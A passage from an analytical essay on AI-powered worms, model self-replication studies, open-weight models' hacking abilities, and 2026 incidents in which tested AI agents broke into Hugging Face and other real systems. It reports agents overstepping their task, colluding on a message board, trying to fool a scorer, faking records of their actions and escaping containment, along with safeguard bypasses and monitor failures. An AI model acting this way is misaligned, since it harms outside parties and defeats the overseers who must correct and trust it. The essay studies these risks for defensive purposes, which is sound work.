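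Guan and colleagues made the network easy to attack in important ways. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software or any other active defence. In a real company, the worm would have to find the vulnerable machines among many secure ones while somebody tried to stop it. In the main runs, the worm also used a shared pool of computing power that the researchers provided. In a separate test, it set up its own model on a GPU machine and launched a copy in 69% of 32 attempts.

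The experiment is good evidence that a fairly small, freely available model can break into different kinds of machines and spread between them, but it gives almost no information about how far such a worm would spread on the real internet.

### What a language model adds

AI adds variety to a worm's attacks. An administrator could stop the Morris worm by closing a few known gaps, but a worm that invents its attacks can look for another gap. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the study, said in Mogensen (2026), *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, that earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions, but this one can learn.

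The worm can also use flaws that became public after its model was trained. The researchers added three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 and let the worm read the published information. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The WannaCry worm, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, used a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. If a worm can act on a public warning within days, organisations that take months to install fixes are at even greater risk.

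An AI worm may also have no central point to shut off. Investigators could block Mirai's servers, but the prototype runs on an open-weight model and has no single controlling server. If defenders clean one GPU machine, the other copies of the worm send their queries to other machines and may infect the cleaned one again.

Lie also pointed out that defenders get the same technology. A program that finds a machine's weaknesses can report them to the owner instead of exploiting them, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own prototype to do this. This helps organisations with staff who read the reports, but it does much less for someone who owns a TV box whose manufacturer stopped issuing updates years ago.

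The Canadian-led team contained its worm much more carefully than Morris, who tested his on the live internet. Several times, the team's worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, so the researchers put all their controls outside the machines it could reach. They also left out features that would have helped it hide, informed the Canadian government and withheld much of the design. But someone else could build a similar worm without these precautions.

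### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

Researchers had already studied the copying step separately. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai instructed AI systems to "replicate yourself" and did not intervene. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reports that systems built on two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, succeeded in five and nine of ten trials, respectively. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that 11 of the 32 systems the team tested next also succeeded. Some of the successful models had only 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer.

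This is less alarming than it sounds, because the systems only had to start a second copy of themselves on a computer they were allowed to use and that already held their files. That is a fairly routine job for a program that can write code and use a command line. A worm also has to get into machines whose owners don't want it there. It is more worrying that some systems in the 2025 paper copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so.

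The UK's AI Security Institute ran a broader test and reached a more cautious conclusion. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, set 201 tasks that covered obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's parameters, copying the model onto new computers and keeping it there. None of the five advanced models tested could do the whole sequence, though they were improving at parts of it. This doesn't really conflict with the Fudan result, because Fudan tested only one part of the sequence.

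Models have since become much better at the rest. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research group Palisade, reports that open-weight models can break into simple targets and copy themselves there. In Palisade's tests, the success rate of Anthropic's best models rose from 6% to 81% within 12 months, and that of OpenAI's rose from 0% to 33%, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

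### Household devices as hosts

Few homes have a GPU like the one the Canadian prototype needs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked whether a worm could run on much cheaper hardware. Their study has three main parts.

In the first, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a language model running on 9 types of unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on 8. This matters because household devices vary so much, and the author of an ordinary worm has to prepare for each type in advance.

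In the second, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, connected them and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) a second. At that speed, a 500-token reply takes over 21 minutes.

The third part tested the full copying cycle on eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed the cycle, though stronger models also could. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could perform many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

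Critics objected quickly, and The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects several responses. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the setup to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the news site The Register raised similar objections. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that the tests left out some security steps.

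Kurtzer is right about the hacking. The simulated devices had an open connection that required no login, so the researchers call their result an upper bound. The objection about self-replication is also strong, because GLM-5.2 was too big for the devices and sent its instructions from a separate server. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the researchers' admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

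The Canadian prototype did break into machines, but it needed a powerful GPU somewhere in the network. The models that fit on a handful of TV boxes still make too many mistakes. As far as these studies show, nobody has yet built a model that is both small enough to run on household devices and good enough to break into them.

Saxton gives an example of how bad very small models can be. He put a one-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls his lights, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. The model followed the rules but then reported switching on a garage light that was not on the list and doesn't exist. A worm that made such mistakes at every step would not spread far.

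A model's size makes it harder to copy, even if it makes no mistakes. Saxton's compressed model took up 768 megabytes. At the same compression, a model with 26 billion parameters would need about 20 gigabytes, which takes most of an hour to send over a connection of 50 megabits a second. Sceptical experts in Live Science's report also mention model size and the suspicious network traffic that copying would cause. A company might well notice that traffic, but a household probably wouldn't.

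A large network of household devices would also have surprisingly little computing power for AI. If someone infected 600,000 TV boxes, as many as Mirai had at its peak, and linked them in groups of 15, they would produce about 1.3 billion tokens a day. At $1 per million tokens, that output would be worth about $1,300, roughly half of what OpenAI's median researcher uses in a day. This is an overestimate, because boxes in different homes would communicate more slowly than boxes on one shelf. Mirai's owners, however, did a great deal of damage without any AI, just by sending traffic.

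### How fast a single release could grow

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of household devices infected by a worm to double over days, whereas Mirai's early doubling time was about 75 minutes. If a worm starts on one device and the number infected doubles every three days, it reaches 1,024 devices after 30 days and about a million after 60. At Mirai's early rate, the 20 doublings needed to reach a million would take 25 hours.

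If owners, manufacturers or internet providers clean up infected devices, and each stays infected for L days on average, the expected number of infected devices after t days is 2^(t/3) × e^(−t/L).

| Average time before removal | After 30 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1.1 billion |
| 10 days | 51 | about 2,600 | about 132,000 |
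| 5 days | 2.5 | 6.4 | 16 |
| 4 days | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The worm dies out if people remove it from infected devices within about 4.3 days, and keeps growing if they take longer. Removal after ten days instead of five leads to about 8,000 times as many infected devices by day 90. For a worm as fast as early Mirai, the limit would be under two hours, which is unrealistic for household devices. An AI worm's slowness therefore helps defenders, but only if someone is checking for infections. A company might clean its machines within four days, but a TV box in a spare bedroom could stay infected for years.

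These figures are averages, and a single release can fail by luck if someone cleans the first device before it infects another. If copying and removal happen at random at constant rates, a release with an average removal time of five days has an 87% chance of dying out. With ten separate releases, the chance that at least one keeps spreading is 76%. The number of people willing to release a worm therefore matters even when any one release will probably die out.

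The model assumes there are always more vulnerable devices to infect, so the billion in the table is not a forecast. It also assumes each new copy spreads as well as the first. In the Canadian experiment, growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, although a network of 33 machines is too small to show what would happen with millions. A worm that adapts might keep finding new kinds of device to infect after a fixed worm had run out of targets, but defenders would adapt too.

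### Who might release one

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes people deliberately releasing an AI worm from an AI agent copying itself on its own initiative, and notes that the second faces extra barriers. Deliberate release is much closer to what has already happened. Criminals release malware all the time, and Morris and Mirai's creators both chose to release theirs. The delegation check fails in the simplest way here, because a person has decided to let the software act freely. Other people's caution about approvals makes no difference, except for that of the people who secure the machines it attacks.

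An agent might also create a worm that its owner never asked for. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language. The agents had conflicting objectives and deployed self-replicating malware against one another. This was a test, and each agent ran on its own virtual machine, so it doesn't show that such malware would have spread further. But translating a program is an ordinary task, and someone who leaves an agent to do it unattended has no reason to expect a worm.

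The forum post *Personality self-replicators* suggests that an agent like OpenClaw could spread without copying gigabytes of model parameters. It would need to copy only the few small text files that define it, which is easier, because it can use a model that somebody else runs. The post describes this as unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but compares it to a computer virus that is hard to get rid of.

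This route avoids the size problem but brings back a central point of control. Somebody would have to pay for every copy's access to a model, or the agent would have to steal it, and a company that recognised the copies could cut them all off at once. If the copies instead used an open-weight model on hijacked machines, no company could cut them off, but the worm would again need machines powerful enough to run the model.

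## How long open-weight models lag behind, and what the delay buys

Nobody can cut off a reckless user who has already downloaded an open-weight model, and its developer can't fix weak safeguards in the copies people already have. The timing of release therefore matters a lot. So far, the most capable models have been closed, meaning that people can use them only through the developer. If open-weight models reach the same level several months later, software makers, banks and hospitals have those months to prepare. The best-equipped defenders would also always have a newer model than the users who can't be cut off.

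### How to measure the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a set of tests. The research group Epoch AI uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind.

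That figure depends on a generous rule. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model needed the higher score, the average lag would be six months. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so by the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The lag then grows daily until a better open-weight model appears.

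Developers can also tune their models to the tests. The forum post *how far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The private figure is probably a better guide to how far open models lag on unfamiliar jobs. Epoch adds that its own estimate may be too low because AI companies don't always release their best models. But defenders gain from an unreleased model only if its developer lets them use it.

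The lag also depends on the type of task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, but a long attack is closer to what an unattended agent would have to carry out.

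Estimates of the lag vary widely for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. AISI found it five months behind on the short tasks and more than seven on the long attack. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put its general abilities about eight months behind. The table adds CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings.

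| Date | Evaluator | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since 2023, general ability | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models of 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
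| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

It's hard to find a trend in these numbers. AISI reports that the lag in hacking narrowed from the six to ten months seen during most of 2025, but Epoch's later figure, from different tests on a newer model, is back at six or seven. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model when it came out in July. Yet UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models.

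### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, give as a main reason the model's skill at building exploits, which are working code that uses a software flaw to attack a system. Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. It gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before other people had anything similar.

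If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, put Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws about seven months ahead of the trend, so open-weight models that kept following the trend would have caught up only in the spring of 2027. AISI also warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat such a jump.

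Some people declared a match much sooner. SecureWorld's *Alert* put GLM-5.2, released in June, in the same range as Mythos Preview at finding bugs. But finding a bug is only part of an attack, and AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2's wider attack skills comparable at best to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

The next version, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights (the trained parameters) for two weeks because of its hacking ability, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives Mythos Preview's score as 83.1%. In an exploit-building test described in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On these measures, restricting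 Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months, near the short end of the predicted range.

Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months suggests a lower level of capability. Counting back from the model's August release gives early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Both results can be right, because Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model may therefore be excellent at finding flaws but less good at the rest of an attack. Estimates of when "the same capability" will become freely available need to specify the skill, because a developer can make one skill available sooner by training for it.

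*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks but sometimes broke its instructions in other tests. A careless owner who only wants a chore done may have more to fear from the model breaking its instructions than from a high score on CyberGym.

GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get round them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI had a similar experience with earlier open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a task, AISI's testers usually just asked again. A user with the weights can also train the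 model not to refuse. A security consultant said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's limits.

### Whether five months is enough

Defenders used some of the time well. Fasano and colleagues write that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* describes one participant's results and Mozilla's argument that they favour defenders in the long run. An attacker needs only one flaw, so months of searching have traditionally been worthwhile. If a model makes flaws easy for everyone to find, the browser's maker can find and fix them first. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both stronger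 models and its engineers' better methods of directing them and filtering the results. An organisation with the model but not those methods would probably gain less.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix, the software's maker ships it and users install it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports a median wait of 19 days before a Firefox fix reached users in a release. Anthropic considers Firefox close to the best case, because it downloads updates automatically and the user only has to restart it. Z.ai's two-week delay was shorter than those 19 days.

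Five months is much longer than a 19-day wait. Organisations as slow as WannaCry's victims, which were two months behind, would have less time to spare, and the delay doesn't help a TV box that no longer gets updates. A large backlog of newly found flaws makes it harder to finish in time, because the people who write and test fixes have to deal with all of them at once.

Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. They can compare the old code with the new and build an exploit for every machine that hasn't updated. This used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from eight of them. It did the same with eight of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without access to the source code.

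By late October, people could turn published fixes into exploits with a model they had downloaded. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases before users could get the update, producing one-click exploits for roughly $1,000 each, about what HurumoAI pays per month for its agents. The head start from Glasswing doesn't help much here, because each new fix gives attackers another flaw to exploit on systems that haven't been updated. An organisation that takes two months to update is exposed for most of that time after each fix, however well it used the head start over the summer.

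It is unclear how much harm has followed. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. This is somewhat reassuring, but a downloaded model leaves no records with a provider, so investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

Later that month, so many critical flaws became public that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the point when AI's risks to computer security began to materialise, though he also thought the strain on emergency teams was a sign that the system was working. These disclosures are poor evidence against open-weight models in particular, because defenders publish flaws too, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had already reported a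 spike in disclosures after Mythos Preview in July, before GLM-5.3 came out.

### From a data centre to a home computer

All these lags concern the largest open-weight models, which few people can run at home. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 370 gigabytes, and Kimi K3 would need about 1,400. A good gaming graphics card has 16 to 32 gigabytes of memory.

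Renting access to an open-weight model is much cheaper than buying the hardware to run it. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the Claude models in the comparison. But a company that rents out a model can refuse a customer, as its developer could, although the customer may find another host. Users need suitable hardware of their own to ensure that no one can cut off their access.

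Models that fit on a home computer lag behind the largest open-weight models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. The largest open-weight models were then about three months behind, so the smaller ones trailed them by up to nine months. If the same holds for Mythos Preview, a model that matches it could run on a home computer by April 2027. This is a rough guess from general benchmarks, and small models may do worse on long tasks than their scores suggest, as they did in Zhou and Freeman's tests of self-replication.

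The second lag may also be shrinking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that around the time of GLM-5.3's release, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, argues that just about anyone with some savings can run it day and night, and expects it to be able to break into real systems. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would take up 160 gigabytes, so those savings would have to cover an expensive workstation.

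A criminal gang can pay for servers, so it has to wait out only the first of the two lags. A hobbyist who wants to run an agent on the family computer usually has to wait out both, and by then defenders have had perhaps a year to prepare.

### What defenders get from open models

Open-weight models also help people deal with security problems. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading US models had blocked its requests. A request to analyse an attack can closely resemble a request to carry one out. A hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own machines without sharing patients' data, and a volunteer project that Anthropic did not select for Glasswing can use one without asking permission.

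Z.ai defends its release on these grounds, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It reports that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The five-month delay also helps defenders. Mozilla used its early access to fix 271 flaws, so attackers with GLM-5.3 can no longer use them against anyone who has updated. SecureWorld relays an argument that restricting American models achieves little if nobody has a plan for comparable open ones, but that argument underrates what defenders can fix during the delay.

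In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that fast. Delangue's point holds for software that updates itself, because one good fix protects every user. Papadatos is right about places where someone has to install each fix by hand, since a better model for finding flaws doesn't give a hospital more staff to install the fixes.

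A longer deliberate delay would help those places most, but no single developer can provide it. Baptista and Chen quote an AI governance researcher who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly justify holding back weights on safety grounds. If another lab with a similar model had released it at once, Z.ai's two-week delay would have achieved nothing, an example of the unilateralist's curse among developers. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risk of certain closed frontier models, but according to The Next Web it reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

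## The AI companies as bold delegators: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The objection about bold users usually brings to mind an amateur, but OpenAI has a security team, a large budget, a reputation to protect and better knowledge of its own models than anyone else. The recklessness of hobbyists matters less if institutions like this hand over autonomy only as a system earns their trust, and the break-in casts doubt on whether they do.

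METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages to one another. METR took no payment, but it agreed not to investigate OpenAI's safeguards or response. The evidence about who was watching the agents therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

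### What OpenAI gave the agents

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and customers could already use a version of that model. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

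The agents had tools such as a command line and a way to install software. Until early July, many also shared one login to the internal service that supplied software packages. Some could reason at far greater length than OpenAI's products allow. OpenAI wanted to know the most these models could do, so it also switched off the filters that stop customers from using the models for dangerous hacking.

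OpenAI did intend to deny the agents internet access and contact with one another, which on paper was stricter than OpenClaw's default settings. It was bold in relying so heavily on the barrier around the test. It ran a very persistent model at enormous scale behind that barrier, with no monitor reading the agents' reasoning.

### From a message board to an attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the same place as a message board. METR counts about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The agents got out of the test environment through previously unknown flaws in software it depended on. They got into Hugging Face through flaws in its systems and with login details that its users had left exposed online.

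About 700 agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

The agents broke into Hugging Face to pass their test, not for money or power. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without attacking its target. But after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how it worked. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI had never implemented the check and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

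The company's technical report gives a simpler motive, that the agents were trying to find solutions online. METR's account fits the evidence better, because many agents already had the right answer or believed their task had no right answer.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Even so, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then continued after another agent posted "GO". A few refused and left. For human groups, Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to others to protect against one person's bad judgement. Here, deference spread the bad judgement because the agents were copies of two models with the same incentive to cheat. Hugging Face, which was harmed, had no say in the decision.

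### Who was watching

People at OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. The leaders who later handled the security response did not know what this meant. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

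On 4 July, the agents overloaded the package service and it failed. Responders then found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They removed the shared login, blocked the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI received an alert about activity on its own systems, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster. That alert led OpenAI to connect the two cases on 20 July.

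The delegation check predicts that people take access back when a system misbehaves. OpenAI took some back, including the shared login, but it restarted the tests two days after finding an administrator-level break-in, while the agents' earlier conduct was still poorly understood. OpenClaw users whose agents kept failing did something similar when they changed the model but left the passwords in place.

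### Precautions that OpenAI already had

OpenAI already had the tools to watch these agents. It was using AI monitors to read models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A review system it offers to customers, in which another model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. The standard instructions and software around its public products can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

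Switching off the filter that blocks hacking was reasonable, because the filter would have made it impossible to measure how well the model hacks. The same reason doesn't justify going without monitoring, because a monitor that only reads and raises alarms doesn't change the score.

OpenAI's estimates probably overstate how well the precautions work by a little, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they ought to catch a repeat. Cutting the number of attackers to a hundredth would also still leave seven of the 700. Those seven might never have found one another, but it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face logins.

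OpenAI could also have removed much of the reason to cheat. ExploitGym included 198 tasks, about a fifth of its 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that could earn credit for reporting a broken task would have had less reason to look for a way round it. OpenAI is now training its models with rewards of this kind.

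### Other tests that reached real outsiders

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and nobody had checked.

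The most serious intrusion reached a database with several hundred rows of data from a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software, and the package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by late July had noticed nothing.

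Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the company discovered in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what they can do before public release. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

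| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Scale | About 1,200 agents on the board | 7 runs, each with one agent | 10 of 122 runs |
| Result | Break-in at Hugging Face | Break-ins at several organisations | Attempts failed, no known harm |
| Who found out first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI |

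AISI, a government body that studies dangerous AI, began its test four days after OpenAI's public warning and two days after Anthropic had stopped all its hacking tests. Anthropic had not yet announced why, but the Hugging Face case alone was a good reason to reconsider open internet access. The institute misjudged how much access was safe, and according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the behaviour was more severe than it had anticipated.

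### A failure of alignment or of security

People who see the break-in as an alignment failure think the central problem is that the models were willing to do it at all. The models had a narrow task, recognised that the attack fell outside it and went ahead. Their training had contributed, as OpenAI found that probing of the surrounding computer systems increased during one of the training runs behind the research model and was sometimes rewarded. People who hold this view expect the problem to grow as agents get better at reasoning covertly. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

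On the security reading, the companies neglected basic precautions. A bank limits what each program can reach, watches the network and investigates alarms, so its security doesn't depend on its software behaving well. Many security practitioners therefore saw the incidents as negligence rather than a new milestone in AI's hacking ability.

Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents within six weeks. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was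 unambiguous.

Yet Anthropic also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. Both explanations can be true of the same incident, since either a model that stayed within its task or a stronger barrier would have prevented it. They differ mainly in what they imply about what will happen as models improve, and about whether companies should work next on the model or the barriers.

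In Anthropic's tests, its live blocking monitors reliably caught this behaviour. But newer monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to conclude, as the model had, that everything was simulated. This supports the alignment side, since a precaution that depends on an honest account from the model can fail for the same reason that the model misbehaves.

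The records may also be unreliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked part of the record of its actions. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received. The fakes METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed more convincing ones.

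*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026), an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, rejects the idea of rogue AI altogether. It argues that a truly general intelligence would question an absurd plan, whereas a language model can only continue the plot it is given. This fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face for a useless clue, but it fits less well with those that called the attack unethical and withdrew. An agent that can't question a bad plan is also no safer to grant access to than one that chooses it.

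### What Kapoor and Narayanan now say

In their September 2026 essay on these incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan side mostly with the security reading. They think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that spending more on control (security measures designed for AI agents) would do more good than spending more on alignment. They don't think control is already solved and only needs to be applied, but they are cautiously optimistic that it can keep up with more capable agents if companies invest enough.

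They also say they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test a model, before they release it widely. They say they underrated how uneven AI progress is, and so how quickly a single skill such as hacking could improve.

The point about testing damages their original argument more than they acknowledge in their summary. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the paperclip robot fails an early trial and goes no further. The research model also failed its trial, and OpenAI later shut it down, but the trial itself was the dangerous event. A developer can't wait until it trusts a model to test it, because testing is how it learns whether to trust the model, and a realistic test of hacking requires giving an untrusted model the means to hack.

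Kapoor and Narayanan find some support for their view in how the incidents ended. The agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. Kapoor and Narayanan expected this from gradual progress, in which small failures give people time to react before large ones become possible.

The harm was small compared with what administrator access would have allowed, but not because OpenAI was cautious. The agents were searching for clues about a scorer and found little of use. Many of their runs ended on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face then shut out the rest. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far more harm in those two days.

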